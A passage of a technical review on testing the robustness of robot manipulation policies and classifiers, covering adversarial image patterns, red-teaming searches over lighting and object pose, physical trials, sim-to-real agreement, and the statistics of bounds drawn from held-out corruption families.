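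The benchmark's score has a built-in ceiling. It divides a classifier's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy that training on the same attack achieved, then averages over the six attacks, so 100 means as good as the ceiling. The standard defence was adversarial training on small pixel changes, which limits either the change to each pixel or the overall size of the change:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against per-pixel attack | Score against six held-out attacks |
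|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel limit of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel limit of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Limit on overall change | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both kinds of limit | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the per-pixel limit from 4 to 16 improved the score against the familiar attack but worsened it against the held-out ones. A developer who tested only the familiar attack would have chosen the wrong classifier. Kang and colleagues conclude that current defences gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems slightly too harsh for the best defence, which achieved about 43% of the attainable gain over ordinary training, although it lost ten points of clean accuracy.

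In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks, with eight for the main test and eleven for tuning defences. They also switched to plain accuracy under attack, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. An ordinary classifier fell from 76.1% on clean images to 1.6% under attack, and the best adversarially trained version of the same network reached 13.9%. DINOv2, a large pretrained model, reached about 27%. Another large model scored 19.2% even though the standard per-pixel attack reduced its accuracy to zero, so robustness to the standard attack is a poor guide to robustness against other attacks.

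That score still averages over attack types. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) also use a stricter measure, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack on it. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 20% of images, its average accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy on the stricter measure could be as low as 60%. Their results confirm that adversarial training generalises poorly to new attacks, and that further training on a new attack can weaken protection against the old ones. Penalising large changes in the classifier's output improved the stricter measure by a modest 5.48% over three attacks.

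### Attacks on imitation policies

Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, ran searches against five kinds of behaviour-cloning policy in simulation. Besides plain behaviour cloning, they tested:

- LSTM-GMM, which has a memory
- Implicit Behavior Cloning, which scores candidate actions and picks the best
- Diffusion Policy, which turns random noise into actions step by step
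- VQ-BET, which builds its actions from a learned list

The search had full access to a policy's weights and produced a single faint pattern to add to every camera image. The table compares that pattern with random noise of similar size and with the patterns found for the other four policies. The two tasks were lifting a cube and pushing a T-shaped block to a target.

| Policy | Lift: random noise | Lift: others' patterns, average | Lift: own pattern | Push: random noise | Push: others' patterns, average | Push: own pattern |
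|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 96% | 93% | 0% | 60% | 21% | 10% |
| LSTM-GMM | 84% | 21% | 0% | 61% | 10% | 9% |
| Implicit Behavior Cloning | 80% | 79% | 64% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% | 100% | 0% | 82% | 73% | 14% |
| VQ-BET | 98% | 96% | 0% | 55% | 23% | 8% |

Most of these policies would have passed an ordinary noise test on the lifting task, yet four of the five failed every time with the pattern made for them. In lifting, patterns made for other policies had much effect only on LSTM-GMM, but in pushing, every policy did worse with them than with random noise. Patil and colleagues take this transfer between policies as evidence that the policies learn some of the same features. It also means that an attacker may not need access to the policy under attack.

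Diffusion Policy lifted the cube in every episode when the perturbation pattern had been made for another policy, but in none when the pattern had been made for Diffusion Policy itself. A tester who used only patterns made for other policies would have judged it completely robust.

How well a common defence worked also depended on the task. The defence averages the policy's actions over several noisy copies of each image. Against a stronger attack that recalculates the disturbance as the robot moves, it raised Diffusion Policy's success at lifting from 25% to 98%, but raised its score at pushing only from 23% to 24%. Patil and colleagues suggest this is because the block can be pushed well in several ways, and averaging two good pushes may produce a bad one.

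### Rare situations written by hand

A person who knows the task can often name a likely failure without any search. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* for Overcooked, a game in which an agent and a human partner cook together. They looked for situations where the right behaviour was clear, turned each into a small test, and then probed trained agents to find gaps in the tests. In one test the partner refuses to give way, and in another the partner has left the keyboard.

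None of the agents trained with deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Average reward predicted these scores poorly. Starting training games from more varied positions lowered average reward but improved robustness. Training with two kinds of simulated partner, one of which imitated people through behaviour cloning, raised reward and left robustness about the same.

For the cup arm, similar tests might start with the cup on its side, or with a second cup already in the gripper. Each test takes little effort to run, and a failure is easy to interpret. But a set of such tests covers only the situations its writers thought of, and Knott and colleagues say it can't guarantee full coverage.

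### Searching over lamps, objects and pictures

Recent searches vary the scene in front of a robot instead of individual pixels. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched over the orientation of objects, the position and strength of a light, and the place of an ordinary picture on the tabletop. Each search tried ten settings in each of 50 rounds. The table gives average success on the four LIBERO suites, first with random settings and then with the worst ones found:

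| Model | Clean | Orientation: random, worst | Light: random, worst | Picture: random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 44%, 17% | 62%, 37% | 67%, 29% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 58%, 32% | 74%, 52% | 79%, 44% |
| UniVLA | 92.7% | 51%, 12% | 88%, 66% | 86%, 36% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 65%, 14% | 95%, 88% | 88%, 54% |

π0.5 loses only 8 points when a picture is placed randomly on the table, but 42 when it is in the worst places found, so random tests alone would make the policy look more robust than it is. The random and worst-case results are much closer under changed lighting, which suggests either that π0.5 copes well with light or that this search didn't find its weak point.

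Searches like this need many closed-loop episodes, so most run in simulation. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) avoids robot runs by making realistic edits to recorded camera images, such as adding a rubbish bin, and predicting how the policy would perform. Cowling found that recorded data can rank policies wrongly, so a tester should still confirm the predicted failures on the robot.

### Are the worst cases realistic?

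Dust or dim light is very unlikely to produce the pixel patterns that Patil and colleagues tested. If nobody is trying to attack the robot, its failure under such a pattern is little evidence of how it will perform day to day. The same objection applies, less strongly, to searches over physical conditions such as object orientation. Around π0.5's worst object orientations on one suite, the failure rate was 98%. When Liu and colleagues spread the orientations ten times more widely, the rate dropped to 18%, the same as for random orientations. The worst cases therefore occupy a small part of the range, and a robot that handles randomly oriented objects will seldom encounter them.

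A tester can answer part of the objection by limiting the search to changes that could really happen. *Eva-VLA* doesn't allow the light to completely overexpose or darken the image, or the picture to cover the objects. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small changes in an object's shape that defeat policies for grasping, insertion and opening drawers. In some runs it caps the average distance that the surface of a drawer handle may move, which keeps the handle close to its original shape.

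These limits keep each case physically possible, but the case may still be unlikely, or one where the robot can't succeed. The orientation search allowed any rotation, including a cup lying on its side, which changes the task because the demonstrated grasp no longer works. Some orientations may defeat every policy, which researchers could check with a ceiling policy or a human operator. Liu and colleagues provide partial evidence by retraining π0.5 on the bad cases they found. Its worst-case failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for orientation and from 45.5% to 24.3% for pictures, which means many of the failures were avoidable. Measuring the improvement fairly requires a new search against the retrained model, because the old worst cases are now in its training data.

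A worst-case score predicts average performance poorly, even when the search has sensible limits. The search is more useful for finding conditions that may persist, such as a badly placed lamp, or that someone could create on purpose.

### When the search finds nothing

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, searched for spotlight settings that would defeat the vision-language-action model SmolVLA. They compared a version trained on unaltered images with one trained on images with strong random changes of colour, brightness and sharpness. These are averages over three LIBERO suites:

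| Training images | Normal light | Random spotlights | Worst spotlight found | Normal light, grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.3% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Randomly altered | 73.1% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 72.8% |

The second model seems immune to spotlights, but the last column shows that it had stopped using colour, which it rarely needed in LIBERO. A model trained the same way was tested on a real arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball. Under normal light it succeeded in 48.8% of trials, about what guessing would give, and 90% of its failures involved the wrong ball. The model trained on unaltered images succeeded in 78.8%. Like the grey-cup policy, the altered-image model couldn't tell the two objects apart, although here the camera was working.

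The search missed this problem because it could change the lighting but not the task. When Watanabe and colleagues left hue out of the random changes to the training images, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. Leaving hue out didn't clearly help π0.5, which still succeeded in about 50% of trials in normal light. That model often chose the wrong ball even when it was trained on unaltered images.

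The worst case a search finds also depends on the range of settings it can vary. On the three suites that both studies used, OpenVLA succeeded in 36% of episodes under the worst light in *Eva-VLA*, but in only 8% under the worst spotlight that Watanabe and colleagues found. Their search could also vary the spotlight's colour, height and beam width. The simulations differed in other ways, so this may not explain the whole gap, but a tester who had run only the *Eva-VLA* search would have overestimated the model's worst-case success.

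A search can also stop too early. In *Eva-VLA*, π0.5 failed in 18% of episodes on one suite with the initial orientations and in 93% after 40 rounds of search. A defence can make a search fail without removing the weakness. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement-learning agents that plan with a world model. Compressing the images, smoothing them or adding noise gave only limited protection once the attack took those steps into account.

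If 300 independent random draws of the corruption produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for draws of the same kind is below about 1%. A search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because its trials aren't a random sample. A tester who can run 1,000 episodes could therefore use 300 for random draws and the other 700 for a search.

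## Trials on physical robots and in unfamiliar places

Many disturbances occur by themselves on a physical robot, whereas in simulation someone has to program them. A towel bunches up under the gripper, rubber pads wear smooth, a metal table reflects the moving arm, and the light fades in the afternoon. Cowling's dim room was one such accident. Contact is also harder to predict than appearance. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain, so a simulation has to use assumed values for them.

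Physical trials take time, equipment and staff, and a failure can break something or leave the robot unable to continue. Studies therefore run few trials. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, whereas a physical study may run 20 trials per condition. If 10 of 20 trials succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 30% to 70%. If 25 of 50 succeed, it is 37% to 63%.

Physical trials are also hard to repeat. A simulator can give every policy exactly the same starting scene, but a person who resets a table by hand can only come close. This weakens the paired comparisons that make simulated tests more precise.

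### Artificial and physical disturbances on the same arm

Lee and colleagues tested SALT, their method for adapting a policy during an episode, on a low-cost robot arm with both software and physical disturbances. The arm put toy cats in cups, stacked blocks, and put a block in a drawer. About 30% of the way through each trial, the experimenters added artificial blur or fog to the camera images, switched off the room lights, or covered the overhead camera with a mesh. They ran 20 trials of each method per task and disturbance, and scored each trial from 0 to 1 with credit for partial completion.

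The fixed policy averaged 0.46 under the artificial disturbances and 0.51 under the physical ones. With adaptation, it averaged 0.61 and 0.62. Most of the benefit therefore carried over to physical disturbances, even though the adaptation used the same settings as in simulation. The two kinds of disturbance were not matched in strength, so the scores don't show which kind is harder. When the lights went out during stacking, no method made meaningful progress. The cameras may have captured too little information for the task, and a ceiling policy could have helped to establish whether they did.

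### Extra objects and a steel table

Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (*Augmentron*, 2026) tested whether training on altered images prepares a policy for physical changes. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,793 demonstrations of three tasks: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. Their method cuts the robot and the task objects out of each recording and generates a new room or table surface. It then projects this scene into every camera view, so that all frames and cameras show the same place. The expert's actions stay the same.

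Masked noise, one of the comparison methods, is much cruder. It leaves the robot and task objects intact but alters everything else with coloured static, coarse pixels, heavy blur, solid black or shifted colours. RoboEngine, another comparison method, generates a new background separately for each frame.

The tests used the original setup, the same setup with irrelevant objects added, and a reflective steel surface in place of the wooden one. Each figure is the success rate over 150 rollouts, 50 per task:

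| Training data | Training steps | Original setup | Extra objects | Steel surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 30,000 | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half real, half Augmentron | 30,000 | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| Real plus two Augmentron copies | 45,000 | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| Real plus one RoboEngine copy | 45,000 | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Real plus one masked-noise copy | 45,000 | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

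The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same amount of data and the same training schedule. Replacing half of the real images raised success by 27 points with extra objects and by 17 points on steel. The paper claims an improvement on every task in every condition, but success with the cup in the original setup fell from 86% to 72%. With 50 rollouts each, the drop could be due to chance.

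The masked-noise trials are the closest physical equivalent to the experiments that train on some corruptions and test on others. With extra objects on the table, the policy trained with masked noise succeeded far more often than the one trained only on real recordings, even though black patches and static look nothing like stray objects. On steel it did no better, perhaps because steel reflects the moving arm, an effect none of the five noises imitates. Both comparisons are loose because the masked-noise policy had twice the data and trained for longer.

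Augmentron's lead over masked noise comes largely from the vase task, where its success rates in the three conditions were 60%, 44% and 28%, compared with 26%, 6% and 6% for masked noise. On the other two tasks combined, masked noise did better in the original setup (90% against 77%) and about equally well with extra objects (75% against 77%), while Augmentron did better on steel (77% against 69%). Augmentron's policy was also trained on three copies' worth of data, compared with two for the masked-noise policy.

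Tandon and colleagues trained only one checkpoint per task and recipe, so their results again don't show how much performance varies by chance between training runs. Success can also depend on which checkpoint is tested. The policy trained with two Augmentron copies put the flower in the vase in 12% of trials with extra objects after 30,000 steps and in 44% after 45,000. Part of that rise may be ordinary progress in training, but a second training run could also differ by more than we would expect from variation among rollouts alone.

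Even this limited design required 2,700 rollouts, with 150 for each of the six versions under each of the three conditions. At up to 40 seconds each, the rollouts could occupy a robot for 30 hours, not counting the time to reset the table.

### New positions, new objects and both

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *R²-WAM*, tested a two-armed robot on folding shirts and clearing bottles and caps from a table. They varied, separately and together, whether the objects were familiar or new and whether their starting positions lay inside or outside the region covered by the demonstrations. They fixed the list of configurations in advance and used the same list for all methods.

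These are changes to the task, not corruptions, but they do show how physical changes combine. The last column predicts the combined result from the single changes by multiplication, as for the driving and LIBERO-Plus results:

| Policy and task | Familiar | New position | New object | Both new | Both, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, shirt | 65% | 35% | 50% | 35% | 27% |
| X-VLA, shirt | 40% | 15% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
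| R²-WAM, shirt | 90% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| π0.5, table | 70% | 45% | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| X-VLA, table | 50% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| Motus, table | 45% | 35% | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Fast-WAM, table | 55% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| R²-WAM, table | 85% | 75% | 75% | 70% | 66% |

Motus and Fast-WAM never folded a shirt in any condition, so retained success cannot be measured for them on that task. Over the eight rows, success averages 62.5% in familiar conditions, 44.4% with new positions, 51.3% with new objects and 38.1% with both. The predicted average for both is 37.6%, so these trials show no sign of the extra harm that pairs of changes caused in LIBERO-Plus.

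With 20 trials per cell, however, the study could easily miss such harm in a single policy. Motus cleared the table in 20% of trials with both changes, below the predicted 35%, but the 95% interval for the observed rate, 8% to 42%, includes the prediction. The intervals also treat all trials as independent, although the study used only three new shirts. More trials with those shirts would provide little evidence about performance on other new shirts.

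R²-WAM retained the most success, but imitation is only part of its training. After learning from demonstrations, it samples its own actions, predicts their results as video, and learns to avoid actions that seem to make less progress than the demonstrator's. Its results therefore don't show that imitation alone would work as well.

### Homes, laboratories and food courts

All of these trials took place in settings the researchers arranged. The company Physical Intelligence went further with a vision-language-action model designed to work in new homes, running every experiment in environments absent from training (*π0.5*, 2025). It used mock homes for numerical comparisons, because they are controlled and reproducible, and three real homes for the most realistic final evaluation. But broad training doesn't guarantee robustness after fine-tuning. The policy that fell from 66.7% to 18.0% when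 Tandon and colleagues added objects was a version of this model.

Developers who test their own model also choose where to test it. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose the places instead, all using the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies in turn from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. The preference adds information because evaluators often gave two policies equal progress scores but preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently.

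The study compared seven policies in 612 such pairings. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 rollouts in all. The ranking from the pairings agreed better with the ranking from all the rollouts than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. This comparison somewhat favours the pairings, because they share tasks and scenes with the full set of rollouts and the conventional test does not. It still shows that a fixed set of tasks can rank general-purpose policies wrongly.

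Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar protocol outside the laboratory in *RoboColosseum*. Over 41 days, up to 30 full-time operators ran 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia, factories in China, and offices, parks and food courts. The evaluators again chose the tasks and did not know which systems they were testing. They recorded success, progress and preference, and rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

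If one site sets easy tasks and another hard ones, raw success rates are misleading. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimate an ability θ for each policy and a difficulty β for each task, with

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A policy whose ability equals the difficulty, β, succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 2 units lower succeeds 12% of the time. The evaluator's rating gives a first estimate of β, which can change with the results. If both policies fail, for example, the estimate rises.

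None of the eight systems, three of which were general AI agents such as GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any category of task. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. When the researchers instead trained policies on 100 demonstrations of each test task, recorded at the test site, π0.5 succeeded in 84.0% of trials on a single research arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. On the single arm, it had ranked last of the five vision-language-action models in the open trials, but it ranked first after this training. The gap can't be attributed to the unfamiliar places alone, because the tasks and starting checkpoints also differed, but a developer who tested only at the training site would get little warning of it.

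Neither network measures robustness to corruption directly. A policy that fails in a food court may have failed because of the lighting, the crowd or the task itself, and there is no undisturbed episode to compare it with. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, and recommend smaller, targeted tests alongside it. The rankings may also depend on the sites. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly divided the sites into two halves, the rankings from each half matched on about 85% of pairs of systems for two types of robot, but on only 59% for a third type, compared with 50% expected by chance.

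### Whether simulation predicts the physical result

If simulated scores predicted physical ones, engineers could run fewer physical trials. A simulator can put policies in the right order and still give the wrong success rates, as in this invented case:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 45% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 55% |

The common measures describe this case very differently:

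- **Spearman correlation** compares only the order. It is 0.5, because simulation swaps B and C.
- **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is 0.93, although every simulated rate is too low.
- **Mean maximum rank violation** weighs each mistake in the order by the gap between the two policies on the robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends it because Spearman correlation ignores that gap. For each policy, one takes the largest gap to any policy that simulation puts on the wrong side of it, and then averages. Here the result is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or 3.3 points.
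- **Mean bias error**, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses for surgical robots, is the average of simulated minus real success. It is −10 points.

In published comparisons, simulated and physical trials often rank policies in a similar order. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated picking with 752 physical picking tasks from the network of Atreya and colleagues and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The agreement for opening and closing things is less certain because there are fewer physical episodes. The 752 tasks make each policy's physical score more precise, but the correlation has only one point per policy. With seven policies, a correlation of 0.96 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.75 to 0.99.

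Researchers can get more data points by pooling tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because rank statistics from the four methods on a single task are unstable. But pooling can hide errors. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 75% of real trials on an easy task and in 25% and 10% on a hard one, and simulation swaps the two policies' scores on each task. The pooled Pearson correlation is still 0.90 because the simulated scores are higher on the easier task, even though they rank the policies in the wrong order on both tasks.

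Agreement between simulated and physical success rates varies more. *DREAM* (2026) compares three kinds of policy on two tasks. Its simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points below the physical ones, but the comparison between policies came out the same. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) predicts outcomes with a learned model of the world instead of a conventional simulator, and its predicted success rates differ from the physical ones by 2.41 points on average.

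An error in the rates also distorts success retained. Suppose a simulator scores every condition 10 points too low. If the cup arm's real success rates are 90% on clean episodes and 63% on blurred ones, its success retained appears to be 0.66 instead of 0.70. Under a harsher corruption that lowers the real success rate to 27%, it appears to be 0.21 instead of 0.30. The error may also differ between conditions, for example if simulated blur is milder than real grease on a lens.

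A high correlation on ordinary tasks doesn't rule this out. The figures from *MolmoSpaces* and *DREAM* measure success under ordinary conditions, not how much of it survives a disturbance. *WorldComposer* (2026) comes closer, with a Pearson correlation of 0.91 across three tasks, four policies and several levels of generalisation. But it pools these conditions, so part of the agreement may come from some being harder than others. To rely on simulated corruption tests, an engineer would need to compare how much the same policies' success drops from clean to corrupted conditions in simulation and on physical robots.

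Such a comparison is laborious because someone has to physically rebuild the same scenes. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes matching textures and camera positions across many scenes as very difficult. Its own check covers three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two of the policies could do this in both settings, and the third failed in both.

### Failures that planned trials leave out

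Even in unfamiliar places, trial rules exclude some of the problems a robot would meet in service. Tandon and colleagues discarded and repeated trials interrupted by a robot or operator fault, which is sensible for comparing policies, but such faults would still affect a customer's robot. Atreya and colleagues first ran each new policy under a trained evaluator who could intervene quickly, and only policies that passed went to the other sites. In all of these studies, people also reset the scene between trials, whereas a robot in service may have to start a task among objects left from the last one.

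Nguyen and colleagues stopped testing two policies because their failures were too dangerous to repeat, one after a single trial with a drawer and the other after nine trials with a microwave. They counted the remaining trials of the planned 25 as failures. The resulting success rate of 0% doesn't distinguish a policy that might break the microwave from one that merely misses the handle. That difference may matter more than the success rate when deciding whether to install a robot.

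Planned trials also tend to miss rare events. If a disturbance occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing it in 150 rollouts is about 1.5%. A fleet that performs 1,000 tasks a day would encounter it about every ten days. Slow changes such as worn gripper pads or a drifting camera mount may not appear in a study of a few weeks.

Records from robots in regular service could fill these gaps, but none of the trials described here includes them, so it is unknown how well the trials' success rates would match those in service. Calculating a success rate in service would require the total number of attempts as well as a list of failures, and that total would have to include attempts that a person rescued without reporting it.

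The records would also need enough detail to identify the cause of a failure. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the command may have come too late. Only a late command would justify adding delays to the next corruption test, and an engineer can't tell that a command was late unless the log has the times of both the images and the commands.

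## How much a passed test says about the open world

Neither simulations nor physical trials can include every disturbance a robot will meet in service, so anyone who relies on a passed test has to reason from tested conditions to untested ones. This is fairly simple if the tested conditions are a random sample of the conditions the robot will meet later. In an open world they aren't, so the usual calculations show only what a test could establish under favourable assumptions.

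Suppose an engineer tests the cup arm under six held-out corruption families, with these invented results:

| Held-out family | Successes in 200 episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 196 | 98% |
| Fog | 192 | 96% |
| Motion blur | 190 | 95% |
| Noisy hand position | 186 | 93% |
| Late commands | 170 | 85% |
| Covered view | 146 | 73% |

The arm succeeds in 95% of clean episodes and 90% of corrupted ones. Even with a covered view, it retains 77% of its clean success rate, so it passes all six families if the pass mark is 70%.

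### Six families are a sample of six

The sample is 1,200 episodes for a claim about these six corruption families, but only six families for a claim about one the arm has not yet encountered. Another 200 foggy episodes would measure performance in fog more precisely, but they would not show how the arm performs with a loose camera mount.

Let q be the share of all families that the arm would pass. If the engineer draws K families independently, the arm passes all of them with probability qᴷ. Values of q that make this probability less than 5% are hard to believe after K passes, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on q is 0.05^(1/K):

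| Families drawn, all passed | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

Six passes out of six are therefore compatible with a policy that fails under almost four in ten new families. One failure among ten families would lower the bound from 74% to 61%. The Wilson interval, another standard formula, gives a similar lower bound for ten passes out of ten. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists that interval as 72% to 100%.

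The first row applies to the split described earlier, which keeps one group of similar families for the final test. If a policy passes on covered views, the tester learns almost nothing about how it handles other mechanisms. Similarity between families also reduces K. Laugros and colleagues measured an overlap between blur and JPEG compression, so a strict tester would count the two as one draw, which leaves five draws in the cup arm's test and a bound of 55%.

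### More episodes or more families

The average success rate has the same problem. If all 1,200 episodes were independent, the 95% interval around 90% would be about 1.7 points either way. But two foggy episodes tend to have more similar outcomes than a foggy one and a delayed one, and the within-family correlation ρ measures this similarity. The six families' success rates have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.1.

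With n episodes per family, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(n − 1). *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, attributes this "design effect" to the statistician Kish. For the cup arm it is 1 + 0.1 × 199 = 20.9, so the 1,200 episodes are worth about 57 independent ones, and the interval is about 7.8 points either way. Other ways of spending the testing time would give:

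| Families | Episodes per family | Total episodes | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 41 | ±9.1 points |
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 57 | ±7.8 points |
| 6 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 60 | ±7.6 points |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 414 | ±2.9 points |

Running ten times as many episodes barely increases the effective sample size, but spreading the same number of episodes over ten times as many families increases it a great deal. The effective sample size can never exceed K/ρ, which is 60 for six families.

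Even ±7.8 points is too optimistic, because the engineer has only six families from which to estimate the variation between families. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that with few groups, standard methods give intervals that are too narrow. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups. Using the t-distribution's multiplier for six groups, 2.57 instead of 1.96, widens the interval to about ±10 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly, but no model can make up for untested families.

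This interval describes the average over all families, and a single new family could be much further from 90%. If success rates are roughly normally distributed, the 95% range for the next family reaches down to about 64%, below the pass mark of 66.5% (70% of 95%).

The adjustment isn't always appropriate. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that you can't decide from the data alone whether to use it. In a sampling problem, the reason to adjust is that the population contains groups missing from the sample. An engineer who cares only about the six listed families can keep the narrow interval, but it doesn't support a claim about a seventh.

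The adjustment can be large in real tests too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for language models on tests with related questions. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of about three. On another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

Robot tests can also have other kinds of groups. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, a robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state the last one left. The paper therefore recommends treating each whole run as one sample, or modelling the dependence between jobs. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026), which compares ways of sending commands to a robot, counts each independently trained policy as one sample. Its 128 test environments measure how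 good a policy is, but they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

A test with many groups can still give a useful interval. *ChunkTrust* (2026) describes a method that changes how much of each action chunk a robot executes. It raised success by 6.8 points across 50 tasks, with an interval of 3.75 to 9.95 points when whole tasks were resampled. More episodes per group also help when the claim is about a single group. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that ten episodes on a task with a success rate near 50% leave an uncertainty of about 30 points either way, and recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about that task.

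### A valid bound for one environment

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate a rigorous lower bound on a cloned policy's true success rate in a new environment from the number of successes observed there. The method needs no knowledge of the policy, the training data or the physics.

A robot arm learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table during training. In tests with other objects present, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials (95% lower bound on the success rate of 64.1%). With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 (lower bound of 3.5%) and often failed to grasp the cup.

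The bounds require independent trials under constant conditions, and Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions in advance. The guarantee would not hold if testing continued until enough trials succeeded, or if the light changed during testing, as it does at sunset. In simulations that met these conditions, the method worked about as promised. For each of five tasks, they calculated 100 bounds, each from 40 trials, and between 90% and 97% of the bounds were correct.

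Each bound applies only to the environment that supplied the trials. An engineer who tested only the table without red objects would have a valid bound of 64.1%, but the policy would fail more than nine times in ten when someone put down a red mug. It was also hard to guess which changes would be harmful. In simulation, new colours for a can and the floor made one policy perform much worse, while a new colour for a cube made little difference to another.

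A tester who samples many environments instead of one has to define the distribution they come from. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) assumes independent draws from a distribution that could include objects, lighting, backgrounds and positions. Repeating the same environment also satisfies the independence condition, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out, but the result then describes only that environment.

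### Nobody draws disturbances from an urn

The bound of 61% for six families assumes that they are a random sample of those the robot will face. In practice, researchers choose families they can think of and program. Blurring an image takes a few lines of code, whereas a worn gearbox is difficult to simulate, so the sample may favour disturbances that are easy to produce.

Researchers may also choose families for their difficulty. For the image-classifier benchmark *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried a varied pool of distortions on current models and kept six that were challenging enough. Fei and colleagues likewise removed the easiest variants from LIBERO-Plus. Passing a deliberately hard set could mean more than passing a random one, but a formula that assumes random draws can't show how much more.

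It is also unclear what the population of families would be. ImageNet-C counts four kinds of blur as four families, while another tester might count them as one. Splitting fog into thin, thick and patchy fog would raise K from six to eight and the bound from 61% to 69%, without adding a new mechanism. A pass rate over families therefore depends on how the tester groups corruptions, as well as on how common each family is.

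Conditions also change after a test. If the tester knew that at most a fraction δ of future cases would fall outside the tested distribution, the success rate could drop by at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the bound for the ice-pouring arm would fall from 64.1% to 54.1%. Vincent and colleagues suggest extending their method to allow for such limited shifts. But the tester has to supply δ, and can't calculate it in an open world without a list of the possible conditions. The two-worlds argument also applies, because past successes don't determine how a policy will respond to a corruption unlike any of the old ones.

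### Identical weights, different results

A repeated test can give a different score even under the same conditions. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) measured this in simulation while editing the weights of π0.5 to correct a misread instruction. On one task, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes. When they reran it with the same weights and random seeds, it succeeded in 8.

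Overall, about a third of the individual outcomes changed on rerunning. In three reruns of a stacking task, between 45% and 58% of outcomes changed. The policy's success rate in those runs was between 36% and 55%, so two unrelated sets of episodes would also disagree about half the time. Using the same seeds apparently did not make the outcomes more repeatable on this task. Abbas and Seraj haven't established the cause, but they suggest that small random differences in the graphics processor's calculations grow as the robot executes whole chunks of actions.

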